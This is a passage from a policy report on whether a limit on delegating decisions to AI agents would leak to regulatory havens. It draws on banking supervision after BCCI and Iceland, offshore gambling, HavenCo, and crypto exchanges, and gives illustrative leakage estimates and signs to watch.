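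The Bank of England could have acted anyway. The Concordat advised host authorities to discourage a foreign bank from operating if its parent was inadequately supervised, or to forbid it if the law allowed. But this advice was only a guideline, and the Concordat acknowledged that bank secrecy laws might prevent a home authority from examining the whole group. Its main weakness in this case was that every supervisor could more or less follow it while treating BCCI as someone else's responsibility.

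### The minimum standards of 1992

The Basel Committee turned the main principles into four requirements in *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992).

The first is that every international bank must have a home authority capable of supervising the whole group. The authority must receive figures on the bank's worldwide business and check that they are reliable, for instance by sending inspectors. It must also be able to stop the bank from opening in particular countries and to prohibit company structures that obstruct supervision. Luxembourg could not have met these requirements for BCCI.

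Before a bank opens in another country, the home and host authorities must both agree to it and consider whether the usual division of supervisory work suits the bank. If the bank is actually run from elsewhere, either authority must start talks about who should lead, and an authority that says nothing accepts the usual division. Under these rules, the Bank of England could still have refused to lead in 1985, but it would have had to refuse openly, knowing that BCCI then had no capable lead supervisor.

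The third standard gives a home authority the right to collect information from the bank's foreign offices. Each authority should secure this right before it agrees to an expansion. Luxembourg had no right to obtain BCCI's records in London.

If a bank falls short of these standards and its home authority isn't working to correct this, the host should keep it out. The host may instead admit it on "stand-alone" terms, under which the host can set any restrictions it chooses but must fully supervise the local business itself. A bank with a weak home authority can therefore lose access to foreign markets, much as a ship registered under a flag with a poor record can lose time in port.

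The standards are not a treaty, and they allow for authorities that are still building up their powers. They were difficult to put into practice. In 1996 the Basel Committee published *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking*, which contains 29 recommendations from a joint group of Basel and offshore supervisors for removing the obstacles.

### The American and European laws

Congress had already passed the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act of 1991, which barred a foreign bank from entering the United States unless a home authority supervised it as a whole and the bank agreed to give American supervisors the information they wanted. The Federal Reserve gained the power to examine any of a foreign bank's American offices, and federal regulators could shut down its American business if it broke the law or took unsafe risks.

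Kerry and Brown thought the act left three problems. It kept out banks with no central regulator but not banks with a lax one. It could not overcome secrecy laws in countries whose banks did no business in America. And the more than 50 American regulators still failed to pass information to one another.

Bingham's most important recommendation for Europe was to outlaw structures that prevent supervisors from seeing how a bank does business. He also wanted European law to require a bank's head office and place of incorporation to be in the same member state, and to forbid "forum shopping" for a lenient supervisor. An EU directive of 1995, often called the post-BCCI directive, made the head-office rule binding. It also required supervisors to refuse authorisation where a firm's links with other companies prevent effective supervision, and auditors to report serious problems. The warning against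 forum shopping remained in the preamble, which guides courts but is not legally binding.

The directive covered insurers as well as banks, so the hypothetical Dutch insurer can't register in Malta to get a more lenient supervisor while its managers stay in Rotterdam. It can still hire a foreign company to run its AI agents, and the head-office rule does not automatically apply to that company.

### Iceland in 2008

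Unlike BCCI, the Icelandic bank Landsbanki did not disguise its structure. Its legal domicile and head office were both in Reykjavik, and one authority, Iceland's Financial Supervisory Authority, was responsible for the whole group. This small agency oversaw three large banks, whose combined assets had reached nearly ten times Iceland's annual output.

Landsbanki offered internet savings accounts under the name Icesave through branches in Britain from 2006 and in the Netherlands from May 2008. Under European rules, which also applied to Iceland, a bank authorised in one country could open branches in the others without further authorisation. The Bank of England explained when these rules took effect in 1993 that the host country remained responsible for a branch's soundness only in relation to liquidity.

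When Landsbanki failed in October 2008, more than 100,000 Dutch savers had deposited about €1.7 billion with the bank. Iceland could not afford to repay foreign depositors at once. The British and Dutch governments compensated most of their savers and later recovered most of the money from the bank's remaining assets.

Dutch supervisors could not have used the strongest part of the 1992 standards, the host country's right to refuse a bank, because European law had removed that right to make trade easier. The banks had a formal lead supervisor in the right place, but it was too weak to oversee them. Kerry and Brown had noticed the same gap in American law.

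A stronger supervisor might have stopped Landsbanki from raising so much money abroad in its last months, though it might not have saved the bank. Banks with far larger supervisors, such as the Royal Bank of Scotland, also needed rescuing that autumn. Kaupthing, another Icelandic bank, offered its British internet accounts through a British subsidiary, over which British supervisors had much more control. Kaupthing failed in the same week as Landsbanki, and the British authorities transferred those accounts to ING, a Dutch bank.

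### Who would supervise an AI operator

Suppose a company handles claims for insurers in the Netherlands and four other countries, all of which require a person to decide every refusal. It is legally domiciled in Argentina, and its AI agents run on rented servers in Malaysia. The eight managers and engineers who decide what the agents may do work in Dublin. Another 30 employees around the world are supposed to decide the refusals.

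Argentina, like Luxembourg, would have a company file and little else. Malaysia could inspect the servers, but the company could move its agents to another country within days. Dublin corresponds to Leadenhall Street, because the people there can change the agents' instructions or switch them off. Ireland should therefore lead the supervision, and a head-office rule would require the firm to incorporate there too.

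Ireland might not want to lead, because it would have to pay inspectors to protect households in other countries. The five market states could respond by refusing the firm until some capable authority agreed to lead. They would also have to judge whether that authority was capable, and that judgment went wrong with Iceland. The certification of national regulators that Trager and colleagues proposed would help them make it.

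A company managed entirely by AI agents would have no head office where people run the business, as BCCI had on Leadenhall Street in London. The countries where it wants to do business could then require it, as a condition of entry, to register in a single country and to base people with the power to stop the agents there.

### What the lead supervisor would need to see

The company's easiest fraud would be to count the same reviewers several times. At 12 minutes a refusal, as in the earlier example, a reviewer who works 1,600 hours a year can decide 8,000. Suppose the company handles 150,000 refusals a year for each of the five countries:

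- Reviewers needed for one country: 150,000 ÷ 8,000 ≈ 19
- Reviewers needed for all five: 750,000 ÷ 8,000 ≈ 94

The company shows each country's supervisor the same list of 30 reviewers, and each supervisor is satisfied because 30 is more than the 19 needed. Only an authority that adds up all five countries' figures can see that people have decided at most 240,000 of the 750,000 refusals, so AI agents must have decided the rest. Heimann told the Senate that owners of American banks had used a similar trick, moving assets between banks with different regulators to improve their examination results. The regulators stopped it by coordinating their examinations.

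The lead supervisor would therefore need a list of every company in the group and every country it serves, a single log of all its decisions, and payroll records showing that the reviewers exist. It should also be able to question the reviewers. Banking supervisors already have comparable powers under the Basel Committee's core principles, which call for full access to a bank's board, managers, staff and records. Cloud billing records could provide a rough check on how much work the agents did.

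The supervisor should also keep its own copy of the log. BCCI had to ship its records to Abu Dhabi, but an AI company could move or delete its logs in minutes.

These checks would catch a company that claims an impossible amount of human work, but not one that employs 94 reviewers who approve whatever the agents suggest. A supervisor would have to test for that separately, for example by inserting some obviously wrong refusals and counting how many the reviewers approve.

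### What a market state could refuse

In banking, the host country is one where a foreign bank opens an office. The claims company has no office in the Netherlands, but the Dutch supervisor has power over the insurers that hire it and could forbid them to send refusals to any company that lacks a capable lead supervisor.

The Netherlands could also admit the company on stand-alone terms, requiring it to form a Dutch subsidiary with its own 19 reviewers, who could not work for any other country, and to keep its logs and some money in the Netherlands. American law protects creditors in a similar way when a foreign bank fails. As the Bank for International Settlements explains, an American liquidator treats the bank's US branch as a separate company and pays that branch's creditors from its American assets. Britain and Luxembourg instead wind up the bank as a single entity.

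Stand-alone supervision needs less help from abroad, but it costs more. The Dutch supervisor has to do all the work itself, and the company loses some of the savings from running one operation for five countries. If the market state is small, the company might prefer to stay away.

Refusing a company also works only if the supervisor knows when that company is behind an application. American regulators turned BCCI away when it applied openly, but it bought four banks through front men. A claims company that the Dutch supervisor had rejected could similarly offer its AI agents through a new Dutch firm with a respectable board. Before letting an insurer use the agents, the supervisor would have to ask who could change their instructions, and then check the answer.

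## Offshore gambling, data hosting and crypto exchanges

A haven for AI hosting would sell its services over a network, as offshore casinos and crypto exchanges do. Customers of these businesses don't have to travel or import anything, so a state that objects has to act through something the seller or customer needs, such as a bank, a payment firm, a network link or staff the state can arrest.

### HavenCo on Sealand

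Sealand is a wartime anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a pirate-radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it an independent principality. In 2000 a group of American entrepreneurs, including Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, founded HavenCo and installed servers there. They wanted to create a data haven that would store material other countries restricted. HavenCo forbade only a few things, such as spam and child pornography.

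HavenCo's founders predicted revenue of up to $65 million by the end of the third year, but the company attracted about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. Grimmelmann (2012), in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, explains that storing data on Sealand did little to protect the data's owner. If an American court ordered a company to hand over its emails, the company had to fetch them from Sealand, and managers who refused could go to prison. To escape the court, the whole company would have had to leave the United States, and Sealand had no room for it.

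Gambling firms also needed to take payments, and they typically had to form a company in the country where they wanted to take them. They then usually rented servers there too. Lackey concluded that "sovereignty alone has little value" without banks.

Other customers could use ordinary countries, hosting speech banned in Europe on American servers or gambling banned in the United States on European ones. Lackey estimated that HavenCo charged ten times as much as comparable hosts on land. The Tibetan government in exile, its one publicly confirmed client, later used a company in Arkansas. A haven for AI agents is therefore more likely to be a country with good data centres and one permissive rule than a place outside the law altogether.

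HavenCo also depended on suppliers it could not control. The company that provided its cable connection to England went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, which caused a two-month outage. The backup satellite link was about as fast as a good home connection.

HavenCo's other weakness was the Bates family. In 2002 the family rejected a customer who wanted to stream films, fearing that the United States would push Britain to pressure Sealand. Lackey says the family took control of the company later that year and kept computers that belonged to him. Bates's son Michael disputes this. Lackey could hardly sue, because a foreign court willing to judge Sealand would probably have rejected its claim to be a sovereign state, and HavenCo's business depended on that claim.

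HavenCo's website went offline in 2008, and the business no longer exists. No government shut it down, so the case is little help in judging whether states can close a data haven. It is better evidence that few firms will pay for one while their customers, managers and bank accounts remain elsewhere.

### How Antigua lost its lead in online gambling

Antigua, a Caribbean state with about 70,000 people, had good fibre-optic connections and began to attract online betting firms in the late 1990s. By 2001 it had 93 licensed gambling organisations with 1,900 employees, according to *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute* (Wohl, 2009). Many of the customers were American. Wohl cites an estimate that online gambling earned $12 billion worldwide in 2005, at least half of it from the United States.

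In 1998 American prosecutors charged 21 Americans connected with offshore betting. One of them, Jay Cohen, who ran the World Sports Exchange in Antigua, returned to the United States to fight the case and received a 21-month prison sentence. In 2002 American authorities also tried to block credit-card and PayPal payments to foreign gambling sites.

Antigua's revenue fell while its neighbours' rose. The figures below come from a gambling consultancy whose data appear in the WTO's *United States* (2007), an arbitrator's decision in the trade dispute that followed.

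| Online gambling revenue | 2001 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Antigua | $1.63 billion | $1.09 billion |
| Rest of the Caribbean, Central and South America | $0.77 billion | $2.07 billion |
| World | $3.53 billion | $15.32 billion |
| Antigua's share of the world total | 46% | 7% |

The United States disputed the Antiguan figures, and Wohl cites a source that puts Antigua's peak revenue at only $90 million, in 1999. The estimates are so far apart that they probably count different things. But employment figures also suggest a decline, since Antigua's gambling firms directly employed 1,014 people in 2001 and 442 in 2006.

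These figures look like the pattern in tax havens after 2009, when pressure on some havens sent business to others. The United States argued instead that Antigua had simply lost customers to new competitors, since US laws applied equally to operators everywhere. Antigua replied that it specialised in sports betting for Americans and so suffered more than its rivals. The arbitrator accepted part of each argument and cut its estimates of Antigua's losses by a third to a half to allow for competition.

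### The payment law of 2006

In autumn 2006 Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which forbade gambling businesses from accepting payments for illegal online bets. The act also led to rules requiring banks and card companies to block those payments.

The law immediately affected companies listed on the London Stock Exchange. PartyGaming, which owned the largest poker site, did 75% of its business in the United States, according to IR Impact's *Boom to Bust* (2007). Its shares fell 58% in a day, and American RadioWorks reports that listed gambling companies together lost an estimated $7.6 billion in value. PartyGaming stopped serving Americans. Card Player's *PartyGaming's Financial Recovery Still Going Slow* reported that its main poker site was still earning $2 million a day less than before the law.

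The managers also had personal reasons to obey. Earlier that year, American police had arrested the heads of BetOnSports and SportingBet at airports in Dallas and New York, according to Gambling and the Law.

Privately owned rivals took over the customers PartyGaming gave up. PokerStars and Full Tilt made hundreds of millions of dollars by continuing to serve Americans, according to Gambling and the Law's *PartyPoker Bets $105 Million on Return to U.S.* Fiedler and Wilcke (2012), in *The Market for Online Poker*, found that the United States was still the largest market in 2010, with 1.43 million active players and $973 million in revenue.

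The United States sued the offshore poker firms PokerStars and Full Tilt in April 2011. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces $731 Million Settlement* (2012) reports that PokerStars agreed to forfeit $547 million and Full Tilt almost all its assets. PartyGaming, which had left the U.S. market earlier, had already settled for $105 million over its business there. By leaving early, it paid less in penalties than the firms that stayed but lost far more business.

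The worldwide industry's revenue kept growing, from just over $20 billion in 2007 to over $35 billion in 2011, according to Goodwin's *Playing Your Cards Right in the Changing U.S. Online Gaming and Gambling* (2012). Offshore poker also survives in the United States, where regulated online poker is legal in only five states. Ignition, Bovada and BetOnline each have between 6% and 9% of the market, according to the data vendor Blask.

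The payment law drove out the firms that had the most to lose, raised the risks for the others and left a smaller offshore trade that has lasted twenty years. A delegation limit enforced through banks might do the same. That would be enough to keep most activity within the rules, but it would not be a success if a few unsupervised operators could do great harm.

### Antigua's case at the World Trade Organization

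Antigua complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 that the American laws broke a trade agreement. The United States had promised in 1994 to open its market for "other recreational services", and the WTO ruled that this included gambling. American negotiators said they had not intended to include gambling, since online casinos did not yet exist.

The WTO's Appellate Body accepted in 2005 that a country could ban online gambling to protect public morals. But the American ban failed because a separate law appeared to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races, and the United States had not shown that it treated foreign and domestic firms alike.

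The United States did not change its laws, so Antigua asked for permission to retaliate by suspending $3.4 billion a year of American intellectual property rights. The United States argued for $500,000 a year. In 2007 the arbitrator allowed $21 million a year, based on Antigua's lost revenue from horse-race betting alone. The United States also withdrew its promise on gambling and compensated Australia, Canada, the EU and Japan with commitments in other industries.

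Antigua appears never to have used its right to retaliate. Its government says the US owes it about $500 million, according to Caribbean Life's *Antigua says the US will never repay it*. In January 2025, the government said a settlement might take another generation (Jamaica Observer's *Antigua believes another generation will be needed to settle WTO dispute* (2025)). The US Trade Representative's page *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* still lists the case as pending.

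States that limit AI delegation could face similar complaints, because old trade agreements may cover AI services that nobody foresaw. A limit would be much easier to defend if it applied equally to domestic and foreign firms. If the Netherlands let Dutch insurers' AI agents refuse claims but barred foreign insurers' agents from doing so, it would repeat the American mistake. A small haven might still gain little by winning, but the Netherlands would have more reason to worry about retaliation if the complainant were the United States.

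### Curaçao's reform

Online gambling revenue rose in Curaçao and other places while Antigua's fell. Curaçao let a few "master" licence holders issue sublicences to other operators, which the government barely supervised.

Curaçao is an autonomous country within the Kingdom of the Netherlands. During the Covid pandemic it needed Dutch loans, and the Dutch government made gambling reform one of its conditions. A law that took effect in December 2024 abolished the sublicences. A gaming authority now licenses operators directly and checks who owns them.

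Some gambling operators have taken licences from Anjouan, an island in the Comoros, instead of Curaçao. The Netherlands could get Curaçao to change its law because Curaçao needed Dutch money, but it has no such influence over Anjouan.

### FTX and Binance

The crypto exchange FTX, an Antiguan company, moved its headquarters to the Bahamas in 2021, soon after the country passed a law to attract such businesses. In November 2022 customers around the world tried to withdraw their money, and about $8 billion was missing. FTX had let its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, use customers' deposits at his trading firm.

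Bahamian regulators froze some of FTX's assets within days. In December the police arrested Bankman-Fried at the request of the United States, and the Bahamas soon extradited him. In 2024 a New York judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. The offshore domicile gave him no protection because the host state cooperated. But neither the Bahamas nor any customer's government had stopped the fraud before FTX collapsed.

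Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, started in China in 2017, soon left, and avoided naming a headquarters for years. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty in the United States to failing to register as a money transmitter and to breaking anti-money-laundering and sanctions laws. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty, according to the IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023). Blockworks' *Yellen* puts the total penalty at $4.3 billion. Zhao resigned and spent four months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

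American courts could claim authority over Binance without knowing where it was based, because it had served American customers. Binance also had good reason to settle, since banks and large investors would probably have avoided an exchange that was fighting criminal charges in the United States.

Binance has since looked for regulators willing to license it. Al Bayan's *«بينانس» تبني إطاراً تنظيمياً في «سوق أبوظبي»* (2026) reports that it now has a regulated structure in Abu Dhabi's financial centre for trading, clearing and holding customers' assets. Emirates 24|7's *Binance gets preliminary approval to establish Asia hub in Bhutan* (2026) reports that it received preliminary approval for a regulated business there in November 2026. Binance had no plans to leave Europe despite problems with its licence there, according to PYMNTS's *Binance Pledges to Remain in EU Following License Troubles*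 (2026). OKX, a rival whose operating company was in the Seychelles, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2025 and has obtained licences in Dubai and Malta.

These exchanges still choose their regulators, but they no longer try to operate without one. The new regulators may not be strict enough; FTX had a licence in the Bahamas when it collapsed.

### Which AI services a state could reach

| Case | Banks and payment firms | Networks | Staff |
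|---|---|---|---|
| HavenCo | Its customers needed banks in the countries where they sold | Its few links failed without government action | No arrests |
| Offshore gambling | Payment controls drove out the listed companies | Played little part | Arrests of executives |
| FTX | Did not stop the fraud | Played no part | The Bahamas extradited the founder |
| Binance | Needed to keep banks and investors | Played no part | The founder pleaded guilty |

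States had far more influence over offshore businesses through their payments and staff than through their networks. An AI service that sells to the public would be open to similar pressure. If a foreign website sold automated legal advice to Dutch households for €20 a month, it would need thousands of card payments, which the Netherlands could order payment firms to block. Card companies have a category for gambling but none for AI that acts without human approval, so regulators would have to identify each website themselves. A free service would have no payments from users to block.

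Payment controls would work badly against services that firms buy for their own use. If a foreign company used AI agents to decide claims for five Dutch insurers and billed each one monthly, banks would see only 60 payments a year. These would look like any other payments for software. The World Sports Exchange, by comparison, had 10,000 customers in 1998.

The United States left ordinary gamblers alone, but the Netherlands could still act against the five insurers through their licences. Sending the work abroad would protect the insurers no better than storing emails on Sealand protected a company from a court at home.

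The hardest case is a firm that runs the AI itself and uses it only for internal decisions, such as whom to promote or which supplier to drop. It might use an open-weight model on its own computers, or agents at a foreign subsidiary. The firm pays no outside seller, and the people affected may never learn that an AI made the decision, so the home state may have no reason to investigate even though it has full authority over the firm.

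The firm's staff are then the best source of information for inspectors, who can question them, and the law can protect staff who report a breach. As a firm delegates more work to AI, fewer staff can explain its decisions. For example, an insurer that replaces 400 claims handlers with AI agents may have only six engineers left who know how it decides claims.

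## How much AI automation would leak from an agreement

Companies that use AI for their own decisions, websites' owners who sell legal advice, delivery robot operators and AI laboratories would respond very differently to a limit on delegation. Forecasters have to examine each kind of work before estimating total leakage.

### Four kinds of AI work

| Kind of work | Can it move? | Would a haven have the compute? | Can the market state see and refuse the result? |
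|---|---|---|---|
| Internal office work, such as choosing suppliers | Yes, within days | Yes, for most firms | Hardly, because there is no sale to inspect |
| Services sold to consumers, such as insurance or legal advice | Yes | Usually | Yes if the seller needs a licence, otherwise only in part |
| Physical operations, such as delivery robots | Seldom | It would need little | Yes |
| AI research | Yes, if the haven has enough chips | Only for smaller projects, unless the haven is a great power | It can refuse the finished model but can't see how the developer made it |

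Economists have tried before to forecast how much office work would move. In 2007 Alan Blinder estimated that 22% to 29% of American jobs could go abroad within a decade or two, though he didn't predict how many would. Baldwin and Dingel's *Telemigration and Development* lists other estimates, from 11% to 38%.

*Overboard on Offshore Fears* (Ozimek, 2019) compared Blinder's offshoring risk scores for 414 occupations with changes in employment over the following decade. The jobs rated easiest to move abroad grown no more slowly than the others. More people were doing them remotely, but from homes in the United States. Some of the data came from Upwork, a freelancing website that profits from remote work. The jobs might also have grown faster if none had gone abroad. Even with these limitations, the share of jobs that could move abroad did not reliably predict the share that did.

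Baldwin and Dingel suggest this is because jobs that people can do remotely tend to depend on language, persuasion and a feel for local customs, so a public relations specialist in Hanoi can't easily replace one in Seattle. Trade in services also falls with distance. In most of their estimates, it falls by more than half each time the distance between countries doubles.

These obstacles would hardly affect an AI agent, since a model writes the same Dutch in Virginia as in Frankfurt. But companies would also lose their usual reason for moving office work. They sent call centres to India because wages were lower there, whereas computing equipment costs about the same worldwide, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, a study of where data centres are most profitable. An insurer that moved its AI agents abroad would therefore save little except the cost of obeying the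 rule.

A firm can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, breaking a rule on internal work without moving anything. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a tax on tokens, or on software connections to a provider's model, could push firms towards computing that avoids both. For internal work, such breaches at home are probably a bigger risk than leakage.

For consumer services, there is a direct measurement of how much activity survives a restriction. Since 2023, 25 American states have passed laws requiring adult websites to check users' ages, and Pornhub and other large sites have responded by blocking everyone in those states. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, followed individual users. Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the leading sites, 50 were on sites that ignored the laws and stayed open. The other 50 hours divided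 as follows:

- 30 continued on the blocked sites through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location
- 10 moved to the sites that ignored the laws
- 10 stopped.

So 80% of the activity that the sites had blocked continued. Free AI services that people use in private, such as a chatbot that gives unsupervised medical advice, might keep about the same share of their use if they were blocked. Insurance is different, because a household wants a policy that a Dutch court will enforce and has little reason to hide where it lives.

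Some companies will give up instead of moving. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) uses the term "regulatory flight" for organisations' decisions not to develop a technology in regions with strict rules. If a company drops an automated service for Dutch customers and nobody replaces it, the amount of automation falls and none of it leaks to another country.

Physical operations would leak least, because most of them have to stay where they are and inspectors can watch the robots at work.

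AI research has already moved in response to a restriction, although that restriction was on chips rather than automation. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent, a much larger Chinese company, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of them. INF Tech had enough chips to adapt an existing frontier model but far too few to train a new one, and a haven for the most advanced research would need many times more.

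A limit on how much AI research developers may leave to AI agents would be difficult to enforce from outside. A state could ban sales of the resulting model in its market, but the research would be finished by then, and inspecting the model wouldn't show whether people or agents had designed the experiments. The data centre's owner might not know who the customer was. Tan points out that customers can use shell companies and VPNs, or split a large training run among several sites.

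### An illustrative formula

The following formula gives a rough idea of how much work would relocate. It is an illustration, not a model that anyone has tested.

relocated share = share deliverable from abroad × share for which moving pays × share for which compute is available × share not caught by market-based rules

The relocated share is the fraction of forbidden AI work that moves to a haven and continues there. Each factor applies only to the work left after the previous one. Suppose a limit forbids AI agents from doing 100 tasks without human approval. Firms could have 60 of them done abroad, and would save money by moving 30 of those. They could find compute for 15, and could deliver 3 without being caught by a market-based rule, so the relocated share is 3%.

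| Scenario | Calculation | Relocated share |
|---|---|---|
| Market-based rules, limited compute | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 3% |
| No market-based rules, limited compute | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 | 15% |
| No market-based rules, ample compute | 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 | 30% |

All the inputs below 1 are guesses, some better informed than others.

The share deliverable from abroad, 0.6, is higher than any of the estimates for American jobs because those estimates include cooks and nurses, while a delegation limit would mainly restrict work that software already does. The share could be 0.9 for a limit on office work and close to zero for a limit on robots.

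The share for which moving pays, 0.5, has the least evidence behind it. Ozimek's results suggest a lower number, since firms left most movable jobs where they were. But the share could also jump if many firms face almost the same choice. Baldwin and Dingel describe a similar effect in a model where a small drop in the cost of trading services causes a large shift in who supplies them. Suppose 100 insurers would each save €1.5 million a year by moving their agents, but moving costs each of them €1.6 million a year. None of them moves. If a cloud company then offers a package that cuts the cost to €1.4 million, they all have a reason to move.

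Whether enough compute is available depends on how much work the limit covers. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, despite American export controls. The median would fill about 33,000 servers, each able to handle the Dutch insurer's million claims a year. An estimate of 0.5 is too low for decisions that need so little compute.

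It may be too high for millions of full-time agents. *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a large data centre takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Reaching full capacity takes roughly another year. A 100-megawatt site could hold about 50,000 B300 chips, enough for half a million agents at ten per chip. So a country that builds quickly could host that many agents about three years after approving the site.

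A permissive law would not make up for slow construction. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, a year's delay costs an American data centre of that size about $550 million, which is more than it would cost if the price of its electricity doubled. Companies would probably rather rent data centres in a country that builds quickly and has ordinary laws than wait for them in a country that builds slowly and has no limits.

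The estimate assumes that market-based rules miss 20% of the work. The adult websites suggest that the figure is closer to 80% for services that people use in private, which would raise the relocated share from 3% to 12%. For licensed insurers, it may be below 20%.

Small errors in these guesses also multiply. If all four guesses in the 3% scenario are too high by half, the true answer is about 0.6%, and if they are all too low by a third, about 15%. The guesses also depend on each other. Good market-based rules make moving less likely to pay, so some firms won't try, and 3% may be an overestimate. Without such rules, more firms gain by leaving, and 15% may be too low.

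### Leakage without relocation

The formula counts only work that firms move. It leaves out foreign rivals that win customers because they don't have to pay reviewers, and outsiders who can afford more agents because the members' limit lowers the price of compute.

How much cheaper compute becomes depends on what the limit requires. A rule requiring human approval would leave rents almost unchanged, because agents would use about as much compute with approval as without it. A cap on the number of agents would free chips for others to rent, lowering rents.

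Suppose again that a limit stops 100 tasks in the member states. Firms move 3 of them abroad, foreign rivals take on 5 more as they win customers, and cheaper chips lead outsiders to automate another 4:

leakage rate = (3 + 5 + 4) ÷ 100 = 12%

These numbers are made up too, but they show how a forecast of 3% relocation could be correct and still miss three-quarters of the leakage.

### Whether a small leak matters

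A leakage rate of 12% means that the agreement achieves 88% of the intended reduction. That is a good result if the harm from delegation grows with the total amount. The harm that concerns Kulveit and colleagues is largely of this kind, because people lose influence as whole economies stop needing them. If 88 of every 100 restricted tasks still involve a person, most of the jobs and influence remain.

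The argument weakens if firms that delegate to unsupervised AI grow faster than the rest. Suppose these firms start with 3% of an industry's sales, and their sales grow 20% a year relative to those of their supervised rivals. They would have about 16% of the industry's sales after ten years and 54% after twenty. If the relative growth were only 5% a year, they would still have less than 8% after twenty years. Whether a small leak undermines the agreement therefore depends on how large an advantage unsupervised AI confers and how long it lasts. Nobody has measured that advantage for a whole industry. Market-based rules would slow these firms' growth only while they needed customers in the member states.

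Total leakage is also the wrong measure where one case can do great damage. If a limit on AI research is meant to stop anyone from building a system that people can't control, a single well-equipped laboratory in a haven could defeat that purpose, even if 97% of the world's research stayed within the rules. A state could tolerate a 12% leak in insurance decisions and still insist on almost none in frontier research.

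Fear of leakage might do more harm than leakage. A government that would accept 12% leakage may refuse to sign if it expects 60%, and companies that oppose the limit have a reason to promote the higher estimate. Each refusal makes the fear more reasonable, because an agreement that covers fewer countries leaks more.

Waiting until every country joins also has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that international coordination limits national sovereignty, reduces experimentation with different rules and can take a long time to negotiate. A group of states could start with a few activities, publish the leakage rate each year and agree in advance what rate would make them reconsider. Hesitant governments would then have a way out that doesn't depend on trusting anyone's forecast.

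### A small state or a great power

A small haven would need to attract both chips and customers, and would be vulnerable to pressure. Malaysia has drawn nearly $100 billion of investment in data centres since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), but it still told its data centres to follow American rules that threatened the industry's growth. If the United States joined the agreement and enforced it, a small state would struggle to host more than a modest amount of forbidden work, and the 3% scenario would be the most relevant.

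The United States would be a far bigger haven if it stayed out of an agreement, because it has about three-quarters of the world's AI compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 China will have around 15%, Europe 5% and all other countries except the United States 11%, which would leave the United States with about 69%.

A Dutch company would barely need to relocate in order to use this haven. It could buy decisions from an American provider as it already buys other software. Compute would no longer be an obstacle, so the formula gives:

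0.6 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 6%

That assumes market-based rules would work as well against American firms as against others. They might not, since the United States has already won its companies an exemption from most of the global minimum tax. If a similar exemption let half the work through instead of a fifth, the relocated share would be 15%. If American pressure led members to abandon market-based rules, it would be 30%.

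Members of an agreement could threaten to close their markets, but a great power can retaliate by withholding important goods, and a small haven has no goods this important to withhold. When the United States extended its export controls to more Chinese-owned subsidiaries in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and weapons. Tan reports that both governments then backed down under a one-year truce.

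An agreement without the United States could have a low leakage rate and still leave most unsupervised AI work untouched. Suppose the members accounted for a fifth of the world's unsupervised AI work before the agreement. If they stopped all of it and none moved elsewhere, the other four-fifths would continue. Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, so an agreement without the United States is a realistic possibility.

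China is currently a less likely haven for foreign firms because it doesn't have enough chips for its own. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China would matter more as a home for rivals that use unsupervised agents to undercut companies in the member states.

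American policy could also make small havens rarer. On November 20, 2026, President Trump said that American companies that build AI data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax", but he gave no details and said he hadn't yet told his own officials (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a serious penalty would leave foreign hosts with much less of it. It would also concentrate even more compute in the United States, whose absence would hurt an agreement most.

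*If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?* (Barnes, 2026), however, suggests that technology companies may turn to Latin America as American voters of both parties come to oppose data centres. If they did, a country such as Argentina, which has permissive company law, could also acquire the chips.

### What to watch

The forecast is that about 3% of the restricted work would relocate under an agreement that includes the United States and has market-based rules, with a plausible range of 0.6% to 15%. Researchers could check this two years after the limit takes effect by sampling decisions in one industry and tracing where each was made and whether a person or an AI made it. If insurers in the member states refuse 10 million claims a year, 3% would mean that AI agents abroad make about 300,000 of those refusals without a person. More than 1.5 million would mean that at least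 one of the guesses behind the forecast was badly wrong.

Some signs would appear earlier:

- **Chip imports that outgrow local demand.** Epoch AI publishes estimates of each country's imports. Mismatched trade records can reveal hidden shipments. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.
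- **Long leases by foreign customers.** Chinese companies have reserved capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, according to Tan. If European insurers signed leases like that just before a limit took effect, they would be planning to use them.
- **Laws that exempt work for foreigners.** A state that requires human decisions for its own residents but not for customers abroad is trying to become a haven.
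- **American demands for an exemption.** These would come during negotiations, years before any data on relocation, and would move the forecast from 3% towards 15%.
- **Too few reviewers.** The Dutch insurer would need about 19 people to decide its refusals. If it employs four, the agents are deciding most of them somewhere.

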